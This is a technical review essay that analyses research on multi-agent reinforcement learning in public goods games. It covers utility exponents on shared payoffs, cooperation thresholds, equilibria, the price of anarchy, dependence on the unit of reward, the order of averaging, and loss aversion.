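|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2.8 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 1 | 2 / 5.4 | 4 / 6 | 8 / 6.8 | 16 / 8 |
| 2 | 2.4 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 14.7 / 12 | 36 / 20 |
| 3 | 2.8 / 6.4 | 8 / 10 | 22.6 / 18.7 | 64 / 40 |

With β = 0.5 or 1, keeping is better in every row. With β = 1.5, the agent should contribute if at least one other agent does, so the game becomes a stag hunt. With β = 2, the agent is indifferent when nobody else contributes and otherwise prefers to contribute.

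### Why the dominance result no longer applies

The earlier proof that keeping always wins assumed that an agent's value rises with its total payoff, which isn't true here. An agent that contributes exchanges 4 private coins for 2 shared ones, and it does so when the increase in (shared payoff)^β is more than the 4 coins it gives up. For example, when the other three contribute, an agent with β = 1.5 prefers 8 shared coins to 6 shared coins plus 4 private ones, even though that leaves it 2 coins poorer.

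The shared payoff is only the agent's own share of the pool, so none of this involves concern for others. An agent with β = 2 would contribute just as readily if the other agents' shares were thrown away. A high contribution rate in this model is also not always good for the group, because the same agent would contribute in some games where contributing makes everyone poorer. With two agents and a multiplier of 0.5, joint contribution leaves each agent with 2 coins instead of 4, but at β = 3 an agent values those 2 shared coins at 8.

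Orzan and colleagues apply the exponent only to the shared payoff because they consider a contribution a risky investment. Its return depends on what the other agents do and on a multiplier that the agent may not know, whereas an agent that keeps its 4 coins is certain to have them. They adapted the formula from Mullett, McDonald and Brown's work on human cooperation.

This reasoning makes sense of the asymmetry, but it also fixes the direction of the result in advance. An exponent above 1 raises the value of any shared payoff above 1 coin, even when that payoff is certain, so it is debatable whether β measures an attitude to risk at all. An earlier workshop version, *Learning in Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), came close to making the result true by definition when it described risk-seeking agents as those "biased towards participating in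 the production of the collective good" under uncertainty.

The workshop version also put an adjustable weight on each payoff, though both weights were 1 in the experiments. If the exponent applied to each payoff separately, β = 2 would have the same effect on the private payoff as a weight of 4, because that payoff is always either 0 or 4 coins. In the four-agent game, an agent with β = 2 would then contribute only if at least two others did, rather than at least one, so defecting would still not be a dominant strategy.

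### Thresholds and equilibria with two agents

Orzan and colleagues analysed the game with two agents and 4 coins each. Their agents average each payoff first and apply the exponent afterwards. If the partner contributes with probability q, contributing is worth (2f(1 + q))^β and keeping is worth (2fq)^β + 4. The paper tabulates the cooperation threshold for q:

| Multiplier | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
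|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"None" means that the agent should keep its coins even if the partner is certain to contribute. The paper's text says that agents should still defect at β = 2 when the multiplier is 1.0 or 1.5, which contradicts its table. The formula supports the table. At a multiplier of 1.5, for example, a lone contributor's share of 3 coins is worth 9 at β = 2, compared with 4 for keeping the coins.

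The threshold changes quickly between whole-number exponents. At a multiplier of 1.5, no partner is reliable enough if β is below about 1.12, and every partner is if β is above 1.26. The threshold is 0.43 at β = 1.15 and 0.13 at β = 1.2. A small error in choosing the exponent could therefore produce agents that cooperate with almost anyone or with no one.

The same formula gives the equilibria for exponents of 1 and above:

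| Multiplier | Mutual keeping is an equilibrium | Mutual contribution is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At every β | When β is above 2.32 |
| 1.0 | When β is below 2 | When β is above 1.36 |
| 1.5 | When β is below 1.26 | When β is above 1.12 |
| 2.5 | Never | At every β |

Orzan and colleagues found the same pattern by searching the agents' possible strategies. For multipliers below 2, mutual contribution and mutual keeping are both equilibria over a range of exponents above 1. Above a multiplier of 2, only mutual contribution remains an equilibrium.

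They also expect mutual keeping to disappear at a multiplier of 0.5 once β is high enough, but this can't happen with 4 coins. A lone contributor's share is exactly 1 coin, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so keeping 4 coins is always better when the partner also keeps. The threshold falls towards zero as β rises but never reaches it.

Below β = 1, the agents almost always keep their coins. They contribute occasionally because the value curve is so steep near zero that the first small amount of shared payoff is worth more than the coins given up for it. At β = 0.5 and a multiplier of 1.5, if one agent never contributes, the other does best by contributing about 4.7% of the time. The contributor then gets a value of 4.19 and its partner gets 4.38, compared with 4 each if neither ever contributed. Orzan and colleagues report two such equilibria, with a different agent contributing in each. By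 the formula, any division of the 4.7% between the two agents is an equilibrium. In practice this is still defection, and the agents still defect in this sense when the multiplier is 2.5, where a risk-neutral agent would always contribute.

### The price of anarchy

Orzan and colleagues use the *price of anarchy* to measure how much the agents lose by acting separately. This is the highest total value the agents could achieve, divided by the total value at their worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means they lose nothing.

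They find a price of anarchy of 1 for every multiplier when β is below 0.5, because mutual keeping is both the equilibrium and the best outcome by the agents' own standards. At higher values of β, the price of anarchy rises because the agents value mutual contribution more but can still end up in mutual keeping. With a multiplier of 1.5, mutual contribution is worth 6^β to each agent and mutual keeping is worth 4, so the price of anarchy is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 2.4 just below β = 1.26. It then drops to 1 because mutual keeping is no longer an equilibrium.

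Raising the exponent a little can therefore make the worst case relatively worse before a further increase removes it. The paper says the price of anarchy eventually returns to 1 in every game, but at a multiplier of 0.5 it keeps growing because mutual keeping never goes away.

The price is also a ratio of values, not coins. At a multiplier of 0.5 and β = 3, joint contribution is worth 8 to each agent and joint keeping is worth 4, so the price is 2. Yet joint keeping, the "bad" equilibrium, leaves each agent with twice as many coins as joint contribution.

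### Training agents with equal exponents

Orzan and colleagues then tested whether learning agents would reach these equilibria. They trained 20 agents for 20,000 epochs. In each epoch, they drew a multiplier at random between 0.5 and 6.5 and picked four agents to play ten rounds. Each agent saw the multiplier and what the other three did in the previous round. About 8% of the games had a multiplier below 1, half had one between 1 and 4 and were social dilemmas, and 42% had one above 4, where even a risk-neutral agent gains by contributing.

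Each agent learned independently with a multi-objective deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total shared payoff and the total private payoff that will follow each action. The agent put each action's two estimates into the utility formula and usually took the action that scored higher. Orzan and colleagues plotted the contribution rate during training, averaged over 20 runs.

With β = 1, the agents learned to contribute when the multiplier was above 4 and to keep when it was below 1. In between, they contributed some of the time, more often at higher multipliers. In every game, they moved strongly towards keeping when β was 0.5, and contributions rose sharply when β was 2 or more.

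In the workshop version, the researchers were puzzled that agents with β = 0.5 kept their coins when the multiplier was above 4, even though these agents value everyone contributing more than everyone keeping. They suggested that other equilibria or the simultaneous training on many games might be responsible. A simpler explanation is that the exponent creates a social dilemma in a game where risk-neutral agents don't have one. At a multiplier of 5.5, an agent assigns a value of 4 to everyone keeping their coins, 4.7 to everyone contributing, and 8.1 to keeping its own coins while the other three contribute.

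At β = 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, the agents settled on neither action. Orzan and colleagues attribute this to mutual contribution and mutual keeping both being equilibria. Both are stable because the trained agents apply the exponent to payoffs added up over the rounds ahead. With ten rounds to go and everyone contributing, an agent expects about 20 shared coins in total, and keeping once would reduce that to 19.5. The squares of these totals differ by almost 20, which is more than the 4 coins gained by keeping. If nobody contributes, a single contribution adds only 0.25, so keeping is better. The two-player analysis of a single round doesn't show that both outcomes are stable. In a single round, mutual contribution would not be an equilibrium, because even if the other three agents contribute, one more contribution raises the value of the shared payoff only from 2.25 to 4, which doesn't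 make up for the 4 coins.

### Mixed populations

Agents in real groups may differ in their risk attitudes, so Orzan and colleagues also gave each agent its own exponent, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agents still kept their coins at multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5. At 3.5 and 6.5, they did not reach the level of cooperation seen when every agent was risk-neutral, even though they were risk-neutral on average.

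The shape of the utility function explains much of this. In a single round with a multiplier of 6.5, an agent whose partners all contribute will join them only if its exponent is above about 0.88. When the exponents have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 41% of agents fall below that. Agents with high exponents can't make up for them, because they would have contributed in this game anyway. With a multiplier of 3.5, the paper's description of a lost cooperative equilibrium is a little misleading, because the multiplier is below the number of players and risk-neutral agents therefore never had a selfish reason to contribute.

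Average cooperation rose in all the games when the standard deviation was 2 or 3. Orzan and colleagues reasonably conclude that high exponents have an especially strong effect, but these populations don't isolate the effect of diversity. A normal distribution centred on 1 gives 31% of agents a negative exponent if its standard deviation is 2, and 37% if it is 3. An agent with a negative exponent prefers a smaller share of the pool to a larger one, which is not risk aversion in any normal sense, and its formula is undefined when the share is zero. If the code replaced negative draws with new ones, the average exponent would be about 2.0 or 2.8 instead of 1, and that higher average could explain the extra cooperation.

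*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar disadvantage to diversity in a theoretical model where all the risk comes from not knowing what one's partner will do. Members of a large population meet at random and play a coordination game. Two who both take the ambitious action get 4 each, and two who both take the safe action get 2 each. If they choose differently, the ambitious one gets nothing and the safe one gets 3.

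In the example, 30% of the population is strongly risk-seeking and takes the ambitious action if at least 2% of the population does. The other 70% is risk-averse and takes it only if at least 88% does. The two groups therefore settle on opposite actions, and neither has a reason to change. The average payoff is 1.97, compared with 4 if everyone were ambitious and 2 if everyone played safe. The risk-seekers do worse, averaging 1.2 while the risk-averse members average 2.3.

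Mohammadi and colleagues also let members make occasional mistakes, and identify conditions under which the population spends nearly all its time in this divided state as mistakes become rare. They then ask how a designer could get everyone to take the ambitious action by making some members more risk-seeking. The designer has to change enough members, and change each of them enough. Doing more of one can't make up for too little of the other. In the example, making the ambitious 30% even bolder wouldn't persuade the other 70%. Changing too few members can also leave the population divided when it would otherwise have agreed on the safe action.

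### Noise in the observed multiplier

Orzan and colleagues repeated each experiment with random noise, with a standard deviation of 2, added to the multiplier that each agent saw. They set negative readings to zero. Noise increased contributions in the games with low multipliers, and in the workshop version, agents with β = 2 learned to contribute even in the games where contributing destroyed coins. At β = 0.5, noise made little difference.

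Even a rational, risk-neutral agent would contribute more in low-multiplier games if it observed the multiplier with this noise. It knows that multipliers are spread evenly between 0.5 and 6.5, and it should contribute if its reading makes it expect a true multiplier above 4, which takes a reading above about 4.4. Such readings occur 7% of the time when the true multiplier is 1.5 and 32% of the time when it is 3.5. So some of the extra contributions are reasonable mistakes by agents that can't tell which game they are in.

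The same calculation predicts that noise will reduce contributions to about 85% at a multiplier of 6.5. In the mixed populations, Orzan and colleagues found no such reduction in the cooperative games. This may be because an agent with an exponent well above or below 1 makes the same choice over a wide range of readings, so an inaccurate reading seldom changes it.

The group's other work seems to contradict the claim that noise increases cooperation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained risk-neutral agents in pairs, with multipliers between 0.5 and 3.5 and the same amount of noise. With noise, contributions fell from 78% to 16% at a multiplier of 1.5 and from 98% to 40% at 3.5. Their earlier paper, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (2023), used a different learning algorithm and included pairs in which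 only one agent had noisy readings.

With two players, a risk-neutral agent in either experiment should contribute when its reading is above 2. The table compares how often that happens with what the agents did:

| True multiplier | Readings above 2 | Uncertain agent, 2023 | Both uncertain, 2024 | No noise, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 31% | Not tested | 12% | 2% |
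| 1.5 | 40% | 36% | 16% | 78% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 61% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3.5 | 77% | 80% | 40% | 98% |

The 2023 agent behaved much as if it followed this rule. The 2024 agents contributed about half as often as the rule implies, so noise seems to have made them worse at the task as well as less informed.

The 78% contribution rate at a multiplier of 1.5 without noise is the outlier in the table. An agent in that game always earns 1 coin more by keeping, and simpler learners that stored a separate estimate for each multiplier did learn to keep. The agents that contributed 78% of the time used a small neural network, which may have carried over behavior learned in games with higher multipliers. Noise could therefore lower contributions in this experiment by disrupting that mistake. In the experiments with exponents, the risk-neutral agents mostly kept at 1.5, so noise could do little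 except raise contributions.

The later paper therefore overstates the earlier finding when it cites the earlier paper as having observed that noise raises cooperation in competitive and mixed games. In the earlier paper, cooperation fell sharply with noise at 1.5, and the small rises at 0.5 and 1.0 did not meet the threshold for statistical significance used in that paper.

### Reputation and communication

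The group has also tried to restore cooperation under noise, always with risk-neutral agents. In the 2024 experiments with pairs, they gave each agent a good or bad reputation. An agent earned a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation was good, or by not contributing when it was bad. This raised contributions under noise from 16% to 33% at a multiplier of 1.5, and from 40% to 65% at 3.5. When 90% of the agents in the pool were programmed to follow this norm, the rates were 98% and 100%.

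Another method replaced most of each agent's reward with the payoff it would have received from playing against a copy of itself. Under noise, contributions rose to 45% at a multiplier of 1.5 and 78% at 3.5. They also rose from 9% to 31% at 0.5, where contributing makes both agents poorer. One likely reason is that the payoff against a copy was calculated from the noisy reading of the multiplier. When the true multiplier is 0.5, setting negative readings to zero raises the average reading to about 1.07, which makes contributing look slightly worthwhile for the pair.

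Communication can help or harm cooperation, depending on which agents are uncertain. In the 2023 experiments, agents could learn to send messages before choosing. When both agents had slightly noisy readings of the multiplier, messages raised the contribution rate from 20% to 54% at a multiplier of 1.5. The rate reached 65% when the agents also kept a statistical model of the multipliers they had seen.

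When only one agent was uncertain, its informed partner learned to deceive it. At a multiplier of 0.5, the uncertain agent contributed 17% of the time without messages and 95% with them, while the informed agent contributed only 9% of the time. When the uncertain agent contributed alone, it ended with 1 coin and its partner with 5. The statistical model partly protected the uncertain agent, reducing its contributions to 47%. The later journal article, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), reports the same contrast between equal and unequal uncertainty.

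None of these experiments varied the exponent, so it is unknown whether risk-seeking agents would be easier to deceive. The utility formula suggests they might be, because an agent with a high exponent needs less assurance about its partner before it contributes, and it would keep contributing after messages that should have made it suspicious.

### Replications and nearby work

No replication or extension of the model with exponents appears to have been published by December 2026, so the results rest on one group's experiments with one learning algorithm. A replication should be feasible because the group has released its code, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Public Goods Games*, which also includes other learning algorithms. Anyone attempting one would have to settle some details, such as the rate of random exploration, which the paper gives as 1% in its main text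 and 10% in its appendix.

The closest later work on agents with different utility functions is *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025). Its agents combine their rewards as weighted sums, so it doesn't test what happens when one component is curved.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, also separate a shared reward from a private one but reach the opposite conclusion about risk aversion. Their agents receive a common reward minus a penalty for their own effort. A risk-averse agent assumes its partners will behave somewhat worse than expected. Qu and colleagues prove that more risk-averse agents contribute more in a class of games where the common reward depends on total effort with diminishing returns.

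In the paper's example, two robots push an object towards a target, which takes a combined force of 1. Each robot's effort reduces its own payoff. Risk-neutral robots each push with an average force of 1/3, so their combined force averages only 2/3. A risk-averse robot gives more weight to the chance that its partner will push too little, so it pushes harder to compensate. With moderate risk aversion, each robot's force rises to 0.4, which is the best level for the pair. With stronger risk aversion, it approaches 0.5, and the extra effort lowers the robots' payoffs by more than the added force raises them.

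The two models give different results because they make different things risky. In the robots' task, a partner's failure makes an agent's own effort more valuable, so a pessimistic agent works harder, whereas in a stag hunt a pessimistic agent gives up.

Orzan and colleagues' agents with β = 0.5 resemble the robots in one respect, which is that a contribution is worth more to them when others contribute less. In the four-agent game with a multiplier of 2, a contribution adds 1.4 to the value of the shared payoff if nobody else contributes, but only 0.4 if everyone else does. The agents still defect, because the low exponent makes even the larger gain worth less than the 4 coins they keep. The robots' extra effort, by contrast, comes from doubt about a partner.

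Qu and colleagues also prove that risk aversion limits free-riding in two-player games with a finite set of actions. An agent that relies on its partner's effort would lose a lot if the partner stopped, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent does some of the work itself. In their experiments, one agent often ended up doing most of the work when the learners were standard, while risk-averse learners shared it and did better with partners they had never met. However, the theorem measures free-riding as the difference between the two agents' costs, which is also zero when neither agent does anything.

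## Units of reward and the order of averaging

With the utility (shared payoff)^β + private payoff, whether an agent contributes or keeps its endowment can depend on the unit its designer uses for money. Suppose each coin in the four-agent game is a dime, β is 2, and the other three agents contribute. If the designer counts in dimes, the endowment is 4, and the agent contributes because contributing has a utility of 64 and keeping has a utility of 40. If the designer counts the same money in dollars, the endowment is 0.4, and the agent keeps it because contributing has a utility of 0.64 and keeping has a utility of 0.76.

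### The condition for contributing

When k others contribute, a contribution costs the agent its endowment c and raises its shared payoff from cfk/n to cf(k + 1)/n. The agent therefore contributes when

(cf/n)^β × [(k + 1)^β − k^β] > c.

Orzan and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows directly from their formula. Multiplying every payoff by a number s multiplies the left side by s^β and the right side by s, so the choice can depend on the unit unless β = 1. With four agents and a multiplier of 2, the agent switches at these endowments:

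| Others who contribute | β = 2: contributes if c is above | β = 0.5: contributes if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.036 |

With an endowment of 4 coins, the supposedly risk-averse agent (β = 0.5) always keeps its coins, and the supposedly risk-seeking agent (β = 2) contributes if anyone else does. Counting the same coins in units of 400 makes the endowment 0.01. The agent with β = 0.5 then contributes whatever the others do, and the agent with β = 2 never contributes.

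The formula makes one unit of shared payoff worth exactly one unit of private payoff, whatever the exponent β. An exponent above 1 increases the value of shared payoffs larger than one unit and decreases the value of smaller ones. Multiplying all payoffs by s therefore has the same effect as weighting the shared term by s^(β − 1). For an agent with β = 2, measuring payoffs in dollars instead of dimes cuts that weight to a tenth.

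A condition given by Orzan and colleagues shows the same reversal. Agents prefer universal contribution to universal keeping when (cf)^β > c. They split this into two cases, with β above log(c)/log(cf) if cf is more than 1 and below it if cf is less than 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 and an endowment of 4 dimes each, β must be above 2. When the same endowment is measured in dollars, β must be below 0.57.

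If the agent applies the exponent to its total over the game, adding rounds works like choosing a smaller unit. That is why ten rounds could make universal contribution stable at β = 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, even though a single round could not.

Some other risk formulas depend on the unit of reward. In the exponential objective that Zhang and colleagues used for optimistic learners, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the optimism parameter by ten. This can make an optimistic agent much more optimistic, but it can't make it cautious.

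### Rescaled and clipped rewards

Programmers often change the scale of rewards to make learning easier. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that in many algorithms, the size of each update is proportional to the returns. The original deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that adapts to the size of the returns as the agent learns.

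Scale still matters for some current learners. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the standard algorithm A2C scored 0.99 on a simple catching game with ordinary rewards, but close to zero, about the level of random play, when the rewards were multiplied or divided by 1,000. Pop-Art restored the score to nearly 1 for the enlarged rewards but didn't help with the reduced ones. But *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes, seemed to neutralise many differences in scale.

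For a risk-neutral agent, these problems affect only learning, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best. For an agent with an exponent on one component, rescaling can also change which policy is best, so a program that trains well afterwards may have learned a different game from the one its designer analysed.

Clipping can remove the exponent's effect. If a program clips the shared and private payoffs separately at 1, and at least one other agent contributes, contributing gives a shared payoff of 1 and no private payoff, while keeping gives a shared payoff of 1 and a private payoff of 1. In a single round, keeping is then worth 2 and contributing is worth 1 for every β.

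Pop-Art is safer because it adjusts the network to keep the predictions in the original units the same. A designer can apply the exponent to those predictions without changing the goal. Applying it to the normalised predictions would make the value of a shared coin drift during training as the agents' returns changed.

### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

The order of averaging gives a further reason to doubt that β measures an attitude to risk here. An agent with several reward components can average its returns and then apply its utility function, or apply the function to each possible return and then average. Researchers call the first objective *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and the second *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). Expected utility theory, like ESR, averages utilities.

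A choice between a sure shared payoff of 4 coins and an equal chance of 8 or nothing shows the difference:

| β | Utility of the average: sure / gamble | Average utility: sure / gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1.41 |
| 1 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 2 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 32 |

An agent that maximises the utility of the average is indifferent at every exponent. If the gamble paid 8.20 instead of 8, it would take the gamble even with β = 0.5. It ignores the spread of its payoffs, so it is risk-neutral about shared coins. Its exponent determines how many private coins it will give up for shared ones. Starting from an average of 4 shared coins, an agent with β = 2 would pay up to 9 private coins to raise that average by one, while an agent with β = 0.5 would pay up to 0.24.

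Orzan and colleagues chose the utility of the average to model agents that care about how they do over repeated interactions. This follows the usual advice, given in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), to use the utility of the average when average performance over many runs matters and the average utility when a single run matters. But this choice makes "risk-seeking" a misleading name for a high exponent. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes only the average utility as "naturally risk-aware".

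The order of averaging also changes how much confidence an agent needs in its partner. In the two-agent game with 4 coins each, the cooperation thresholds are:

| Multiplier | β | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

An agent that actually likes risk therefore isn't always quicker to cooperate. At a multiplier of 1.5, a contributor's shared payoff is 3 or 6 and a keeper's is 0 or 3, so both actions are gambles. For exponents between 1 and 2, the utility curve bends most sharply near zero, so the keeper's gamble gains more from its spread. Above 2, the contributor's gamble gains more, and at exactly 2 the two methods give the same choices.

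With β = 0.5, the occasional contributions described earlier also disappear if the agent values each outcome separately and then averages the utilities. It never contributes, because a lone contribution gives it 1.73 and keeping gives it 4.

In a footnote, Orzan and colleagues describe the average utility as a lower bound on the utility of the average. This is true only for concave utility functions, which here means exponents up to 1. When β = 2, the average utility is an upper bound. For the gamble in the example, it is 32, while the utility of the average is 16. The paper's equation for choosing actions applies the utility to expected returns, which matches its stated objective, but the footnote leaves some doubt about what the code computed.

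### When no equilibrium exists

If agents maximise their average utility, a finite game always has an equilibrium. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves this by first calculating each player's utility for every outcome. The result is an ordinary game with one number per player for each outcome, so Nash's theorem applies. The paper also proves that when utilities are linear, averaging the utilities is equivalent to taking the utility of the average payoffs.

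If agents maximise the utility of their average payoffs, there may be no equilibrium. In Rădulescu and colleagues' example, two players receive the same pair of payoffs, which always adds up to 4. One player wants the two average payoffs to be as unequal as possible, while the other wants them to be equal. Whatever strategies they choose, at least one player can move the averages in its preferred direction by changing its own strategy.

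*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) shows that an equilibrium does exist if every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave, which roughly means that players like balanced payoffs at least as much as extreme ones. Orzan and colleagues' formula meets this condition when every exponent is above 0 and at most 1. Strictly convex utilities don't guarantee an equilibrium in general. But the public goods game still has one if all agents share an exponent of at least 1, because contributing never becomes less attractive as more agents contribute. Everyone keeping their endowment is an equilibrium unless a lone contributor would gain, in which case everyone contributing is an equilibrium.

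A mixed population may have no equilibrium. An example is two agents with 4 coins each and a multiplier of 1.5, where the first agent has β = 0.5 and the second has β = 1.25. If the second agent keeps, the first does best by contributing 4.7% of the time, which is just enough to make the second prefer to contribute. The first then stops contributing, so the second goes back to keeping, and the cycle repeats. The second agent never gains by randomising, because its utility is convex. If both agents instead maximise their average utility, they both keep, which is an equilibrium.

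The cycle occurs only if the second agent's exponent is between about 1.23 and 1.26, so it should be rare in this game. But Orzan and colleagues' mixed populations included exponents above and below 1, and agents in such a population could keep changing their behaviour even if they learned perfectly.

Ropke and colleagues also prove that when all utilities are convex, both methods give the same equilibria without randomisation. This result requires payoffs that don't depend on chance. Suppose the multiplier in the four-agent game is equally likely to be 0 or 3.6, and β = 2. A lone contributor has an average utility of 6.48, compared with 4 for keeping, so it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to keep. It is an equilibrium for agents that average payoffs first, because the utility of the lone contributor's average payoff is only 3.24.

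A mediator's advice can sometimes make a game stable when it otherwise wouldn't be. Rădulescu and colleagues find recommendations for their game that neither player would replace with a different single action. However, the player who wants equal payoffs could raise its utility from 3.75 to 4 by tossing a coin to choose between two actions, so the result holds only if players can't randomise after hearing the advice.

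Prospect theory leads to a similar problem when players use it to evaluate their own randomised strategies. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) gives a two-player game in which one player overweights small probabilities. As the opponent's behaviour changes, this player's best strategy jumps from always choosing one action to choosing the other at least 99.6% of the time. The opponent would randomise only if this player chose both actions with equal probability, which is never its best strategy, so the game has no equilibrium. Phade and Anantharam ensure that an equilibrium exists by letting players be uncertain about which randomised strategy the others have chosen.

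The same idea works for the cycle above. If the agent with β = 0.5 meets partners from a large population with β = 1.25, there is an equilibrium in which about 3% of those partners always contribute and the rest always keep.

Most of this work covers games without changing states, as *MOMAland* (2024) points out. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games that move between states over several steps. They find that an equilibrium always exists if agents apply the utility function to each step's rewards and then average the results, but may not exist if agents apply it to their average return, even when more of either reward component always increases utility.

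Lin and colleagues also criticise the average utility because it can favour an option that is worse on average. In their example, an agent whose utility is the sum of the square roots of its two rewards prefers a sure 0.4 of each to a coin toss that gives either 1 of the first or 1 of the second, although the toss averages 0.5 of each. This is a fault if only the long-run averages matter, but it is reasonable for a risk-averse agent playing once to accept a lower average in return for certainty.

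### Ways to remove the unit dependence

The simplest repair is to divide both payoffs by the same fixed amount before applying the exponent. If that amount is the endowment, the condition for contributing becomes

(f/n)^β × [(k + 1)^β − k^β] > 1,

which has no unit of money in it. In the four-agent game, an agent with β = 2 then contributes if at least two others do, and an agent with β = 0.5 always keeps. The designer still has to choose the fixed amount, and a different choice can change the agent's behaviour. But the choice is now explicit, and switching from dimes to dollars no longer matters.

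Dividing each payoff by its own maximum, a common way to scale quantities from 0 to 1, would be a mistake here. Keeping would then always add 1 to the private payoff, while contributing would always add less than 1 to the shared term. So the agent would keep at every positive exponent and every multiplier, including those at which a selfish, risk-neutral agent would contribute.

A designer can also weight the payoffs explicitly, using w × (shared payoff)^β + private payoff, but must then multiply w by s^(1 − β) whenever the payoffs are multiplied by s. With β = 1, w needs no adjustment, the order of averaging makes no difference, and the agent contributes when w is above n/f, which is 2 in the four-agent game. Lin and colleagues prove that a game with positive linear weights always has an equilibrium. But a linear agent's choice in a single round doesn't depend on how many others contribute,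 so linear weights can't represent an agent that cooperates only when enough others do.

A designer who wants to study risk should apply one function to the total payoff and then average the resulting utilities. Both changes are necessary, because an agent that applies an increasing function to its average total maximises the average. With a power function, the unit of reward then has no effect on choices. This design also restores the earlier result that keeping dominates in a single round with a fixed multiplier below n, so a high exponent no longer produces cooperation there.

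The original formula is still useful for a designer who wants to control how agents trade off shared payoffs against private ones. Ropke and colleagues use the same form, with an exponent of 2, to represent a gym-goer's preference for running over lifting. The exponent can also produce agents that cooperate only when others do, which linear weights can't. Averaging first makes sense when the goal is long-run balance. In the gym example, an athlete who wants equal progress in fitness and strength does best by alternating between running and lifting, even though no single session is balanced.

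Orzan and colleagues also kept the endowment at 4 coins, so their comparisons between exponents are valid for that endowment. The comparisons show that agents contribute more when shared payoffs above one coin count for more, which is narrower than the claim that risk-seeking agents cooperate more. A direct test would be to repeat the training at β = 2 with a weight of 0.01 on the squared shared payoff. This is equivalent to an endowment of 0.04 but avoids the learning problems that tiny rewards can cause. At a multiplier of 2, the formula predicts that these agents would keep their coins even when everyone else contributes.

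## Reference points and loss aversion

Applying prospect theory's value function to both the shared and the private payoff removes the dependence on the unit of money, because changing the unit then rescales both values by the same factor. But the designer must then choose which level of each payoff counts as zero. In the four-agent game, this choice can determine whether an agent contributes at a multiplier of 2 or still keeps its coins at a multiplier of 10.

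### Loss aversion in two separate accounts

Suppose an agent keeps separate accounts for its private and shared payoffs, values the change in each with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, and adds the two values. Contributing takes 4 coins out of the private account. The pool multiplies those coins by f, and a quarter of the resulting 4f coins, or f coins, returns to the agent's shared account.

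If keeping is the reference point, contributing brings a private loss of 4 coins and a shared gain of f. The agent contributes when

f^0.88 > 2.25 × 4^0.88, which means f > 4 × 2.25^(1/0.88) ≈ 10.05.

If having contributed is the reference point, keeping brings a private gain of 4 coins and a shared loss of f. The agent contributes when

2.25 × f^0.88 > 4^0.88, which means f > 4 / 2.25^(1/0.88) ≈ 1.59.

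Without loss aversion, both conditions reduce to f > 4, whatever the exponent. That is the same line as for a selfish, risk-neutral agent.

At a multiplier of 2, an agent that treats keeping as normal keeps, because contributing would bring a gain worth 1.84 and a loss worth 7.62. An agent that treats contributing as normal contributes, because keeping would bring a gain worth 3.39 and a loss worth 4.14. For every multiplier between 1.59 and 10.05, the agent sticks with whichever action it regards as normal, so loss aversion stabilises existing free-riding as well as existing cooperation. Between 4 and 10.05, it even stops an agent that treats keeping as normal from making contributions that would leave it richer.

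The effect occurs only if the agent evaluates its payoffs separately. An agent that added them together first would keep its coins at a multiplier of 2 from either reference point, as the dominance result implies.

In groups of other sizes, an agent contributes only if the return per coin, f/n, exceeds 2.51 from the first reference point or 0.40 from the second. In a pair, a multiplier of 0.9 gives a return of 0.45 per coin. An agent that treats contributing as normal would therefore go on contributing, even though this makes both members poorer.

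### Giving to a pool and taking from it

Experimenters can change people's starting point without changing the payoffs. In a "give" game, players start with tokens and may put them in the pool. In a "take" game, the tokens start in the pool and players may withdraw them. If people valued their own account and the pool separately, and measured gains and losses from where the tokens started, they would leave more in the pool in the take game than they would contribute in the give game.

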